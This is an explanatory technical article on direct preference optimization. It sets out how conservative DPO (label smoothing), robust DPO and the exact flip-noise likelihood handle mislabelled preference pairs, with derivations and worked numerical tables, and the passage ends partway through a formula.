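# Label smoothing and conservative objectives in direct preference optimization

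## What does DPO assume about its labels, and what happens when some are wrong?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one that an annotator preferred (the chosen response) and one that the annotator did not (the rejected response). Training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a more direct way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers still use it. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert lists Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3, two model families from late 2025, as recent examples, although he thinks most laboratories now have the engineers to get higher peak performance with other methods.

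DPO labels can come from people or from models, and Lambert notes that strong language models label most current DPO data. In either case, the standard DPO loss has no term for the chance that a label is wrong. Label smoothing and related changes to the loss add one, and the best known of these is conservative DPO (cDPO).

### The Bradley–Terry model and the DPO loss

RLHF first fits a reward model, a network that gives each response a score, and then uses reinforcement learning to steer the language model towards responses with high scores. To get from scores to labels it needs a theory of how annotators choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(y) is the reward of response y, then

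P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))] = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the difference in reward counts. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 3 gives 95%, and no finite difference gives certainty.

The reinforcement-learning stage carries a penalty. It maximizes expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the model in training and a reference policy. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training, and β is a positive number that sets the price of moving away from it. The problem has an exact solution: multiply the reference probability of each response by exp(r(y)/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved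 this for the reward instead of the policy:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Here π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference policy give to y as an answer to the prompt, and Z is the rescaling factor. Nobody can compute Z in practice, since it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to one prompt, so it cancels in the difference, and the language model can then do the reward model's job. With y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one, the reward difference is

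h = β × [log(π(y_c)/π_ref(y_c)) − log(π(y_r)/π_ref(y_r))],

and the DPO loss on the pair is −log σ(h), the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the label that the annotator gave.

The quantity h is the margin. Its first logarithm is the change in the chosen response's log-probability since training began, and its second is the same change for the rejected response. The difference between them is the log-ratio gap, measured in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. Multiplying this gap by β gives the margin in units of reward. At β = 0.1, a margin of 1 requires a gap of 10 nats. At β = 0.01, which *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) uses in its fine-tuning tests, it requires 100. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to its reference for the same margin. Because these are probabilities of whole responses, often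 hundreds of tokens long, a gap of 10 nats can be the sum of many small changes. The margin depends only on the difference, so it can rise while both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls faster.

### Why the margin keeps growing

The gradient of the loss on one pair is

−β × (1 − σ(h)) × [∇ log π(y_c) − ∇ log π(y_r)].

The bracket sets the direction of the update, up for the chosen response and down for the rejected one. The factor 1 − σ(h), which Lambert labels "how wrong", is the gradient weight. Under Bradley–Terry, it is the model's current estimate of the probability that the annotator would have picked the other response.

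| Margin h | Log-ratio gap at β = 0.1 (nats) | σ(h) | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −30 | 0.047 | 3.05 | 0.953 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.731 | 0.31 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 6 | 60 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so every pair has a margin of h = 0 and a weight of one half. The weight shrinks as the margin grows but stays positive at every finite margin, so no finite margin minimizes the loss. The gradient from a pair with a single label therefore keeps pushing its margin up for as long as training lasts.

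*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) analyses a simplified policy in which the margin is a linear function of the parameters. A small gradient step on a pair raises that pair's margin h by an amount proportional to 1 − σ(h). Summed over many steps, this means the training time needed to bring the margin from 0 to h grows as exp(h) + h − 1, which is about 22 units for a margin of 3, 408 for a margin of 6 and 22,000 for a margin of 10. The margin therefore grows without limit, but only logarithmically in time, and it stays finite in practice because most runs end after a few passes over the data. The problem is that its final value depends on the learning rate and the length of the run, and only weakly on how strongly people preferred the chosen response.

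Bradley–Terry models uncertain choices, so it can account for disagreement between annotators when a pair has many labels. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes the expected DPO gradient as the difference between the true probability that annotators prefer the first response and the model's probability, σ(h). If 80% of annotators prefer the first response, the expected gradient for that pair reaches zero at σ(h) = 0.8, a margin of about 1.4. With one label, the observed share is 100%, which only an infinite margin can match.

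β offers no protection here. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) repeats an argument from the paper that introduced IPO, a rival loss: when the reward gap has to go to infinity, the policy overfits whatever the strength of the KL term. β fixes the exchange rate between nats and reward, and an infinite reward gap means an infinite log-ratio gap at any rate.

The single-pair argument leaves out one limit on this effect, which is that all pairs share the network's parameters. Two similar pairs with opposite labels therefore act somewhat like two labels on the same pair, and their gradients partly cancel. They cancel less when the network can tell the two pairs apart, as a large language model often can after seeing the same data several times.

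### Flipped labels

A flipped label records the opposite of the actual preference. The flip rate, ρ, is the share of labels in a dataset that are flipped. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard assumption that flips are random, so each label is flipped with probability ρ, regardless of the pair.

A flipped label records a preference for the first response as a preference for the second. Annotators can also disagree without any label being wrong. If two responses differ in reward by only 0.4, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that about four in ten annotators will pick the slightly worse one, and their labels accurately record their choices.

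Nobody can reliably tell from one label whether it is correct or flipped. Luo and colleagues prove that even an idealized judge, who knows the true rewards and considers both cases equally likely beforehand, errs with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)), where d is the true reward difference. This probability is 27% when d is 1 and 5% when d is 3.

Real errors also don't fit the assumption of random flips. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) list annotator disagreement, the biases of models that act as judges, and superficial cues such as length or confident wording as sources of error. A judge that favours long answers will repeatedly mislabel pairs in which the worse answer is longer. Liang and colleagues cite studies that put the share of wrong labels between 20% and 40%.

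Suppose annotators prefer the first response with probability p, and each label is flipped at random with probability ρ. Liang and colleagues show that an ideal DPO run then fits p + (1 − 2p)ρ instead of p. With p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.2, the fitted probability falls to 0.74 and the margin (its log-odds) shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.05. In this averaged case, random flips make the model less confident but don't change which response it prefers, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

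Wrong labels have a different effect when the model fits labels one at a time, because DPO's gradient weight is largest where the model most disagrees with the label. Rafailov and colleagues considered this weighting useful and found that the language model could degenerate without it. If the labels are right, a pair on which the model disagrees with the label is one it has yet to learn, so a larger gradient helps. But a model that has learned the general pattern of the preferences will also disagree with flipped labels, and the loss cannot distinguish the two cases. Liang and colleagues call the weighting "aggressive" and warn that it can amplify noise. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) points out that the gradient on a flipped pair makes the worse answer more likely.

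Suppose 10 of 100 similar pairs are flipped, and the model favours the better response by a reward difference of 3. Each of the 90 correct pairs has a weight of 0.047, for a total of 4.3. Each flipped pair has a margin of −3 and a weight of 0.953, for a total of 9.5, so a tenth of the data supplies more than two thirds of the total weight. If the network treats all 100 pairs alike, the reward difference falls to 2.2, where σ(h) = 0.9 and the two groups balance, as the averaged picture predicts. If it can tell the flipped pairs apart, the two groups' gradients don't cancel, and it gradually learns the wrong preference on those ten.

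Every pair starts with a weight of one half, so the imbalance appears only as the model learns. Discarding the pairs with the highest loss is an unreliable remedy under plain DPO. In an example from Liang and colleagues, with 30% of labels flipped and annotators split 60 to 40, a clean pair is certain to have a lower loss than a flipped one only once the model's probabilities are within four percentage points of their final values. These problems are consistent with tests by Luo and colleagues, in which DPO's win rate (the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its responses to those of a comparison model) fell steadily as the flip rate rose.

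### Label smoothing in ordinary classification

Image classifiers had the problem of an unreachable target years before DPO. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and converts the logits into probabilities. The usual training target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, which no finite logits can produce. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) argued that this target encourages overfitting and makes the network too confident to adapt. It proposed a softer target, in which the correct class is replaced, with probability ε, by one drawn at random from all K classes. On average, the correct class then has a target of 1 − ε + ε/K and every other class has ε/K. With 1,000 classes and ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the correct class's logit is about 9.1 above the others, whereas under the usual target a larger gap always lowers the loss.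 The softer target improved accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, by about 0.2 percentage points.

*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) collected results from image classification, speech recognition and machine translation, where label smoothing had come into use. In speech recognition, smoothing cut the word error rate from 8.9 to 7.0 or lower. In translation, it raised the quality score slightly, from 25.3 to 25.8, even though the model became worse at predicting the exact next word. The paper also reported that smoothing brought a network's confidence closer to its accuracy.

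None of this work started from the idea that the labels were wrong. Chen, Ziyin and colleagues (2020) considered wrong labels more explicitly in *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization*. They analysed training sets with some mislabelled examples and predicted a single best amount of smoothing.

A DPO pair is a classification problem with two classes, since the only question is which response is better. The smoothing rate ε usually has a different meaning in DPO than in image classification. In image classification, ε is the probability of replacing the label with a random draw from all the classes. With two classes, that draw returns the correct label half the time, so ε = 0.1 gives a target of 0.95. Work on DPO usually defines ε as the assumed chance that the label is reversed, so the target is 1 − ε, and a target of 0.95 corresponds to ε = 0.05.

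With that soft target, the gradient weight on a pair changes from 1 − σ(h) to (1 − ε) − σ(h). Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed this change in 2023 as cDPO. The new weight reaches zero at a finite margin, about 2.2 for ε = 0.1, and is negative above it, so training reduces larger margins. The user has to choose ε, which may not equal ρ, and every pair gets the same target whether its label is right or wrong. In the example with 100 pairs, smoothing at ε = 0.1 lowers the weight on each flipped pair from 0.953 to 0.853, so training still strongly favors the wrong answer, while the weight on each correct pair drops from 0.047 to −0.053.

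## How does conservative DPO work?

Conservative DPO changes only the loss on each pair, keeping DPO's data, reference policy and margin. It comes from Mitchell's 2023 note, *A note on DPO with noisy preferences & relationship to IPO*. *Provably Robust DPO* takes the name and the loss from that note, cites Mitchell among others for the assumption that wrong labels are random flips, and gives the derivation step by step.

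### From random flips to the loss

The derivation starts with a fixed chance ε, the same for every pair and below one half, that the recorded label reverses the true preference. The recorded label can then arise in two ways. Either the chosen response really is better and the label is correct, or the rejected response is better and the label is reversed. With σ(h) as the model's probability that the chosen response is better, the probability of seeing the recorded label is

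(1 − ε) σ(h) + ε σ(−h).

The natural loss would be the negative logarithm of this sum. cDPO uses something slightly different. Jensen's inequality implies that the logarithm of a weighted average is never smaller than the weighted average of the logarithms. Moving the logarithm inside the sum therefore gives an upper bound on the natural loss, and that upper bound is the cDPO loss:

L(h) = −(1 − ε) log σ(h) − ε log σ(−h).

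*Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) uses the same Jensen step to reach the same loss. The bound is exact at h = 0, where the exact flip-noise loss and the cDPO loss both equal 0.693, and it loosens as the margin grows. With ε = 0.1 and h = 3, the exact loss is 0.15 and the cDPO loss is 0.35. At still larger margins, the exact loss keeps falling towards 0.105, while the cDPO loss rises without limit. cDPO's finite target therefore comes from the Jensen step, since the flip assumption alone doesn't produce one.

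Ordinary label smoothing gives the same formula without assuming that any labels were flipped. It replaces the hard label 1 with the soft target 1 − ε in the usual classification loss. *Provably Robust DPO* notes this equivalence and adds that Wang and colleagues (2024) had already trained RLHF reward models with an identical loss, which gave better results than ordinary RLHF on noisy data.

The formula can also be read in a third way, as a weighted sum of two DPO losses. *Would I Lie To You?* (Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović, 2024) writes the cDPO loss as 1 − ε times the DPO loss on the recorded pair, plus ε times the DPO loss on the same pair with its responses swapped. cDPO therefore trains on every pair in both directions at once and gives the recorded direction more weight. This takes almost no extra computation. The implementation in PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.rlhf.loss.dpo*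 computes both terms from the four log-probabilities that plain DPO already uses, and its default ε of 0 gives plain DPO.

### Where training on a pair stops

The gradient of the cDPO loss on one pair is

−β × [(1 − ε) − σ(h)] × [∇ log π(y_c) − ∇ log π(y_r)].

Only the weight differs from DPO's gradient, where it is 1 − σ(h). The cDPO weight is zero when σ(h) = 1 − ε, that is, when the model's probability matches the soft target. Solving for h gives the target margin:

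h* = log((1 − ε)/ε).

The second derivative of the loss with respect to h is σ(h)(1 − σ(h)), which is positive everywhere, so this is the only minimum. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović also prove this for a loss of the same form on a separate reward head, a small added component that scores responses. They show that the loss is convex and that the difference between the two scores converges to log((1 − ε)/ε).

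| Smoothing rate ε | Soft target | Target margin h* | Log-ratio gap at β = 0.1 (nats) | Log-ratio gap at β = 0.01 (nats) | Loss at the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.60 | 46 | 460 | 0.056 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 29 | 294 | 0.199 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 22 | 220 | 0.325 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 14 | 139 | 0.500 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 8.5 | 85 | 0.611 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 4.1 | 41 | 0.673 |

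Even a 1% smoothing rate replaces DPO's infinite target margin with a finite one. The target margin depends only on ε, while β determines the log-ratio gap needed to reach it. A finite target can still allow a large change in the policy. If both responses are 300 tokens long and share the change equally, the 22-nat gap at ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1 requires shifting each token's log-probability by about 0.04 on average, and the 220-nat gap at β = 0.01 requires a shift of about 0.37.

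At the other end of the range, Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović aligned a model with 551 million parameters using β = 0.6 and ε = 0.25, which gives a target margin of 1.10 and a gap of only 1.8 nats. They wanted the language model to stay near its starting point while the reward head learned to score its answers, and they cite Mitchell's note for the claim that cDPO converges to a fixed distance from the reference model. However, the loss fixes only the gap between two changes in log-probability on the training pairs, and both changes can still be large if they go in the same direction.

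In the simplified policy of *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, DPO raises the margin of a single pair from 0 to 2.9 in about 20 units of training time, while cDPO with ε = 0.1 raises it to 2.0. By the time DPO reaches 6, cDPO has settled at its target of 2.2. So the two losses give fairly similar results on a short run with modest margins, and cDPO makes a large difference only on pairs that DPO would have pushed well past the target.

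Pairs can also overshoot the target, because updates for other pairs change the same network. Training then pulls their margins back down, but slowly, because the weight approaches only −ε for pairs far above the target, compared with 1 − ε for pairs far below it. With ε = 0.1, a pair 3.8 units above the target (h = 6) has a weight of −0.10, while a pair 3.8 units below it has a weight of 0.73.

The last column of the table gives the loss floor, the lowest loss possible on a pair. It equals −(1 − ε) log(1 − ε) − ε log ε, the entropy of a coin that lands on one side with probability ε. At ε = 0.1 the floor is 0.325 nats. DPO's loss can approach zero, so someone used to DPO training curves could mistake a cDPO run that levels off at 0.33 for one that has failed to learn. Every run starts at 0.693, and at ε = 0.4 training can lower the loss by only 0.02. Loss values from runs with different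 smoothing rates are therefore comparable only after subtracting each run's floor. The remainder is the KL divergence between the soft target and the model's probability, and *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes cDPO as minimizing this divergence. The loss also rises again once the margin passes the target. At ε = 0.1, a pair with a margin of 6.9 has about the same loss as a pair before training.

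### A separate soft target for each pair

The target in cDPO can differ from pair to pair. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* writes cDPO with a soft label p̂ for each pair, which may come from a vote among several annotators or from a judge model's scores. The gradient weight becomes p̂ − σ(h), so the pair stops affecting training when the model's probability equals p̂. Using a single ε is the same as setting p̂ = 1 − ε for every pair.

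The same paper objects that cDPO makes unnecessary updates on close calls. When p̂ is 0.5, the two responses are equally good and the target margin is zero. If the model has a margin of 2 in favour of one of them, the cDPO weight is −0.38, a considerable push that only evens out the two log-ratios. The paper's own loss multiplies the margin by 2p̂ − 1, so evenly matched pairs contribute nothing.

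The paper supports the objection with a toy problem that has 100 possible actions and a linear reward function. The training data clustered around the 20th and 70th actions, and the Bradley–Terry model supplied the preferences. cDPO fitted those preferences accurately, but the policy derived from its fitted rewards peaked in a low-reward region. DPO and the paper's own loss put probability on high-reward actions instead. This is a real drawback of stopping at the right preference probability, though the result depends partly on the set-up. The policy is the data distribution multiplied by the exponential of the reward, so a common but poor action can remain the most likely one even when the reward is accurate. Hard labels exaggerate differences in reward, which has much the same effect as lowering β. A user who wanted a stronger preference for high-reward actions could lower β directly.

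### A weaker label signal and a pull towards zero

The effect of smoothing on wrong labels is easier to see after splitting the loss into two parts. Since −(1 − ε) log σ(h) is the same as −(1 − 2ε) log σ(h) − ε log σ(h), the cDPO loss equals

L(h) = (1 − 2ε) × [−log σ(h)] + ε × [−log σ(h) − log σ(−h)].

The first part is the DPO loss, scaled down. The second part has the same value for h and −h, so it doesn't depend on which response was labelled as chosen. It is smallest at h = 0 and grows roughly in proportion to the size of the margin once the margin is large, so for every pair it pulls the policy's preference between the two responses back towards the reference policy's.

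The second part of the loss also equals 2ε times the average DPO loss when the label is chosen by a fair coin flip. This coin flip is the two-class version of the random draw in image classification. Assuming that 10% of labels are reversed is therefore equivalent to training on the recorded label 80% of the time and on a label chosen by coin flip the other 20%.

The cDPO loss can be written more simply as −log σ(h) + εh, because log σ(h) − log σ(−h) = h. This is the DPO loss plus a penalty of ε per unit of margin in the direction of the label. *Provably Robust DPO* states the matching result for gradients, that the cDPO weight is the DPO weight minus ε for every pair, whatever its margin. Below the target margin, cDPO updates are therefore smaller than DPO's, both towards the better response when the label is correct and towards the worse one when it is flipped. Above it, the cDPO weight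 is negative, so training on a correctly labelled pair lowers the better response's advantage.

Flipping a pair's label changes its DPO gradient by β times the update direction, whatever the model's margin h for the better response. This is because DPO's weight is 1 − σ(h) under the correct label and σ(h), in the opposite direction, under the flipped one, and the two weights sum to 1. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, use this property to defend DPO against attackers who deliberately reverse labels. They mainly study log-linear policies, where log-probabilities are linear in the parameters up to a normalizing constant. For these policies, the update direction also stays the same throughout training, so a flip shifts the pair's gradient by the same vector at every step.

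The same calculation for cDPO gives weights of (1 − ε) − σ(h) and σ(h) − ε, which add up to 1 − 2ε. The label-free part of the loss cancels because it is the same under both labels. Flipping a label therefore changes the gradient under cDPO by 1 − 2ε times as much as under DPO. This factor is 0.8 at ε = 0.1 and 0.2 at ε = 0.4.

cDPO's label smoothing shrinks the difference in loss between a label and its reversal to 1 − 2ε of its former size, whether the label is correct or wrong. If 10% of labels are wrong, they still make up 10% of the label signal after smoothing. cDPO has no information about which labels are wrong, so it can't reduce their influence more than that of the correct ones.

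Yang and colleagues treat pairs unequally. The size of the shift from a flipped label depends on how different the two responses are in the model's features, and is the same whichever response the label favours. In their log-linear setting, a developer can compute it before training, without knowing which labels are wrong, and remove the K pairs whose reversal would do the most harm. They tested this on 160,000 pairs of Reddit responses after reversing the 30% of labels with the largest possible effect. DPO ended at a KL divergence of 0.155 from the policy it would have learned on clean data, and trimming reduced this to 0.018. They call the 30% rate a severe stress test, and the flips were concentrated on the pairs that trimming removes. When they reversed fewer labels, the loss of good data could outweigh the benefit. Their policy was also a small linear model over sentence embeddings,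 far simpler than a language model. The result shows that treating pairs differently can help when errors are concentrated in pairs that can be identified in advance, which uniform smoothing doesn't take into account.

### A correct label and a flipped label, side by side

Suppose a model already favours the better of two responses by a margin of 3, and ε = 0.2, so the target margin is 1.39. The table compares the gradient weights at this and other margins. A positive weight pushes the model towards the response labelled as preferred, which is the better response when the label is correct and the worse one when it is flipped.

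| Model's margin for the better response | Correct label, DPO | Correct label, cDPO | Flipped label, DPO | Flipped label, cDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.05 | −0.15 |

If the label is correct and the margin is 3, DPO still pushes weakly towards the better response. cDPO instead reduces the margin, because a margin of 3 corresponds to a probability of 0.95 and the soft target is 0.8. If the label is flipped, the margin is −3, and DPO pushes almost as hard as it can towards the worse response. cDPO also pushes towards the worse response, but about a fifth less strongly.

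As a result, correct and flipped labels under cDPO both reduce the model's preference for the better response at a margin of 3, whereas correct labels under DPO still weakly increase it. cDPO also increases the relative influence of flipped labels at smaller margins. At a margin of 1, a flipped pair has 2.7 times the weight of a correct pair under DPO and 7.7 times under cDPO, because cDPO subtracts 0.2 from both weights, which removes most of the smaller one.

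For any ε below one half, cDPO, like DPO, pushes a mislabelled pair in the wrong direction as long as the model still favours the better response. The model then disagrees with the label, so the pair's margin h is negative and σ(h) is below 0.5. Since 1 − ε is above 0.5, σ(h) is less than 1 − ε, which makes the cDPO weight positive.

cDPO helps later, if the network can tell a flipped pair apart from similar pairs and starts to memorize its label (bottom row of the table). DPO then keeps increasing the margin for the worse response indefinitely, while cDPO stops at a margin of 1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 0.8, and pulls the margin back if it goes higher. The model still ends up preferring the wrong answer on that pair, but with less confidence. cDPO limits the model's confidence on correctly labeled pairs to the same extent.

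Correcting the label would require a different weight for that pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss that estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. When the estimate is zero, the gradient is the same as DPO's. When it is 0.5, the pair has no effect, and above 0.5 the gradient reverses and trains the model towards the response labelled as rejected. According to the paper, cDPO cannot do this, and neither can rDPO, another loss that applies one correction to every pair. However, an estimate that wrongly exceeds 0.5 would reverse a correct label. Luo and colleagues showed that one can seldom tell from a single label whether it is wrong, so the estimate has to draw on other information.

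### The first steps of training

At the start of training, every margin is zero, so every DPO weight is 0.5 and every cDPO weight is 0.5 − ε. The first cDPO gradient therefore points in the same direction as DPO's but is 1 − 2ε times as large. At ε = 0.4, the cDPO weight is 0.1 and the gradient is a fifth the size of DPO's.

Under plain gradient descent, a gradient a fifth the size would produce a step a fifth as long, but developers usually train language models with Adam or one of its variants. These optimizers divide each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. If every gradient shrinks by the same factor, the estimate shrinks too, and the factor largely cancels. The first steps of a cDPO run are therefore nearly the same as those of a DPO run with the same learning rate, even at a high smoothing rate. The cancellation is imperfect because Adam adds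 a small constant to the divisor, and because a developer who clips gradients above a fixed size will clip the larger DPO gradients more often.

The two runs start to differ as the margins spread out, because subtracting ε from every weight is no longer the same as multiplying every weight by a constant. With ε = 0.1, a pair at a margin of 1 loses 37% of its DPO weight, while a pair at a margin of −1 loses 14%. After Adam rescales the total gradient, pairs that the model gets wrong according to their labels count somewhat more than they would under DPO. Some of these pairs are difficult but correctly labeled, and others have flipped labels.

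Dividing the two-part form of the loss by 1 − 2ε shows what is left after the constant factor cancels:

−log σ(h) + [ε/(1 − 2ε)] × [−log σ(h) − log σ(−h)].

The first term is the full DPO loss, so flipping a label changes the gradient of this rescaled loss exactly as much as it does under DPO. The coefficient on the label-free term is 0.125 at ε = 0.1, 0.33 at ε = 0.2 and 2 at ε = 0.4. With an adaptive optimizer, raising the smoothing rate therefore mainly strengthens the pull of every margin towards zero, and does little to reduce the influence of individual labels.

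## Does label smoothing correct for flipped labels?

Label smoothing does not correct for flipped labels, although the derivation of cDPO assumes that a known share ε of the labels is wrong. Random flips pull the model's learned preferences towards 50%, and smoothing, averaged over many labels, pulls them further in the same direction. Two other losses use the same ε and can recover the original preferences. One is the exact likelihood of the recorded labels under random flips, which the cDPO derivation replaces with an upper bound. The other is robust DPO (rDPO), which Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in *Provably Robust DPO*.

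### Three losses from one flip rate

For a pair with margin h, the three losses are:

- exact likelihood: −log[(1 − ε) σ(h) + ε σ(−h)]
- cDPO: −(1 − ε) log σ(h) − ε log σ(−h)
- rDPO: [−(1 − ε) log σ(h) + ε log σ(−h)] / (1 − 2ε)

cDPO adds the DPO loss on the reversed label, while rDPO subtracts it and then divides by 1 − 2ε.

By Jensen's inequality, the cDPO loss is never below the exact one. The size of the gap also has a meaning. Once the model has an opinion about the pair, Bayes' rule turns the prior chance 1 − ε that the label is correct into an updated chance:

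w = (1 − ε)σ(h) / [(1 − ε)σ(h) + εσ(−h)].

The gap between the two losses equals the KL divergence between the prior probabilities that the label is correct or flipped, (1 − ε, ε), and the updated ones, (w, 1 − w). It is zero when the model gives each response an equal probability of being the better one, and it grows as those probabilities move further from equal.

The gradient weight is w − σ(h) under the exact likelihood, where w is the posterior probability that the label is correct, and (1 − ε) − σ(h) under cDPO. cDPO is therefore the exact likelihood with w fixed at its prior value, 1 − ε. Suppose ε = 0.2 and the model favours, by a margin of 3, the response that the label rejects. By Bayes' rule, the label has only a 17% chance of being correct, so the exact weight is 0.12. cDPO still uses the prior probability of 80%, so its weight is 0.75.

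| Margin h for the labelled response | DPO | cDPO | Exact likelihood | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.998 | 0.798 | 0.007 | 1.331 |
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.753 | 0.119 | 1.286 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.833 |
| 3 | 0.047 | −0.153 | 0.035 | 0.381 |
| 6 | 0.002 | −0.198 | 0.002 | 0.336 |

All weights in the table are for ε = 0.2. The exact weight peaks at one third, at a margin of about −0.7, then falls towards zero as the model contradicts the label more strongly. This is useful if the model is right about the pair, but if the model has learned something false, it also reduces the weight on labels that could correct the error. The other three losses still give contradicted labels a large weight, and rDPO gives them the largest.

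### What each loss learns from repeated labels

As before, annotators prefer the first response with probability p, and each label flips at random with probability ρ. When a pair has many labels, the share for the first response is

q = (1 − ρ)p + ρ(1 − p).

Each loss settles where its average gradient weight is zero. For DPO this is at σ(h) = q. Under cDPO, labels for the first response have a target of 1 − ε and labels for the second have a target of ε, so the average target is q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε, or

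ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

The exact likelihood models the observed share q as ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(h), which gives σ(h) = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε) at the optimum. rDPO has the same optimum, which equals p, the preference before any flips, when ε = ρ.

In the earlier example with p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.2, DPO learns q = 0.74. With ε = 0.2 as well, cDPO learns 0.644, while rDPO and the exact likelihood learn 0.9. The true preference is 0.4 above an even split. The flips shrink this to 0.24, a factor of 1 − 2ρ, and cDPO shrinks it again by 1 − 2ε, to 0.144. DPO would learn the same 0.644 from labels with 32% flipped. Smoothing also has this effect on clean data, where cDPO with ε = 0.2 learns 0.74, the same value DPO learns when a fifth of the labels are flipped.

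| True preference p (margin) | DPO | cDPO | rDPO and exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (0.41) | 0.560 (0.24) | 0.536 (0.14) | 0.60 (0.41) |
| 0.90 (2.20) | 0.740 (1.05) | 0.644 (0.59) | 0.90 (2.20) |
| 0.99 (4.60) | 0.794 (1.35) | 0.676 (0.74) | 0.99 (4.60) |

The two responses keep their order in every row, and will whenever ρ and ε are both below one half. The second shrinkage therefore doesn't matter if a task only requires identifying the better response. But DPO's policy also depends on the size of the margin, because it multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β). A smaller margin at the same β leaves the policy closer to its reference. Lowering β can only partly offset this, because the fraction of the margin that cDPO keeps varies with p. In the table it is about 36% at p = 0.6 but 16% at p = 0.99, so no single β restores both.

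Luo and colleagues fitted a linear preference model to simulated data with random flip rates between 10% and 40%, and found that the flips mainly shrank the fitted parameters. The error was 0.63 of the true parameters' length for DPO, 0.41 for rDPO and 0.39 for the exact likelihood. The angle between the fitted and true parameters, which measures whether the model has learned the right kind of preference, was 0.383 radians for both DPO and rDPO and 0.374 for the exact likelihood. rDPO therefore restored much of the scale but did not improve the direction. The simulations did not include cDPO.

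The exact likelihood did better when the flips fell only on clear-cut pairs, those with a true reward difference of at least 3.5. Its angle error was 0.093, compared with 0.147 for rDPO, 0.150 for DPO, and 0.078 for a fit on fully corrected labels. The falling weight should help most in this case, since the model can detect a flip on an easy pair. With no flips, the exact likelihood had an error of 0.31 and rDPO had 0.45, both worse than plain DPO's 0.16.

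*Provably Robust DPO* argues for rDPO on the grounds that, under random flips, the average values of the other two losses, cDPO and the exact likelihood, differ from the DPO loss on the true label. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* makes the same objection to cDPO. The difference matters much more for cDPO than for the exact likelihood, because the exact likelihood still has its minimum at the right probability given enough labels, while cDPO's minimum is at the wrong probability however much data there is.

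### rDPO as smoothing with a negative rate

rDPO removes this bias by construction. Write L₊ for the DPO loss on the true label and L₋ for the loss on its reversal. With probability 1 − ε the recorded label is correct, and the rDPO loss is [(1 − ε)L₊ − εL₋]/(1 − 2ε). With probability ε the label is flipped, and the loss is [(1 − ε)L₋ − εL₊]/(1 − 2ε). In the average, the L₋ terms cancel and the coefficient on L₊ is [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which is 1. The average rDPO loss on noisy labels is therefore the DPO loss on clean ones.

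The earlier example of 100 similar pairs, ten of them flipped, with a margin of 3 for the better response, illustrates the correction. The table adds up the gradient weights at ε = 0.1, counting pushes towards the better response as positive.

| Loss | 90 correct pairs | 10 flipped pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.27 | −9.53 | −5.26 |
| cDPO | −4.73 | −8.53 | −13.26 |
| Exact likelihood | 3.77 | −2.62 | 1.15 |
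| rDPO | 15.52 | −10.78 | 4.74 |

DPO on 100 correct labels would have a total push of 4.74, the same as rDPO on the noisy ones. rDPO reaches that total by pushing harder on every pair, including the flipped ones, and its advantage depends on the pushes from the correct and flipped pairs cancelling. If the network can tell the flipped pairs from the correct ones, rDPO drives the model towards the wrong answer on the ten flipped pairs faster than DPO does.

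Since log σ(−h) = log σ(h) − h, the rDPO loss simplifies to

−log σ(h) − [ε/(1 − 2ε)] h.

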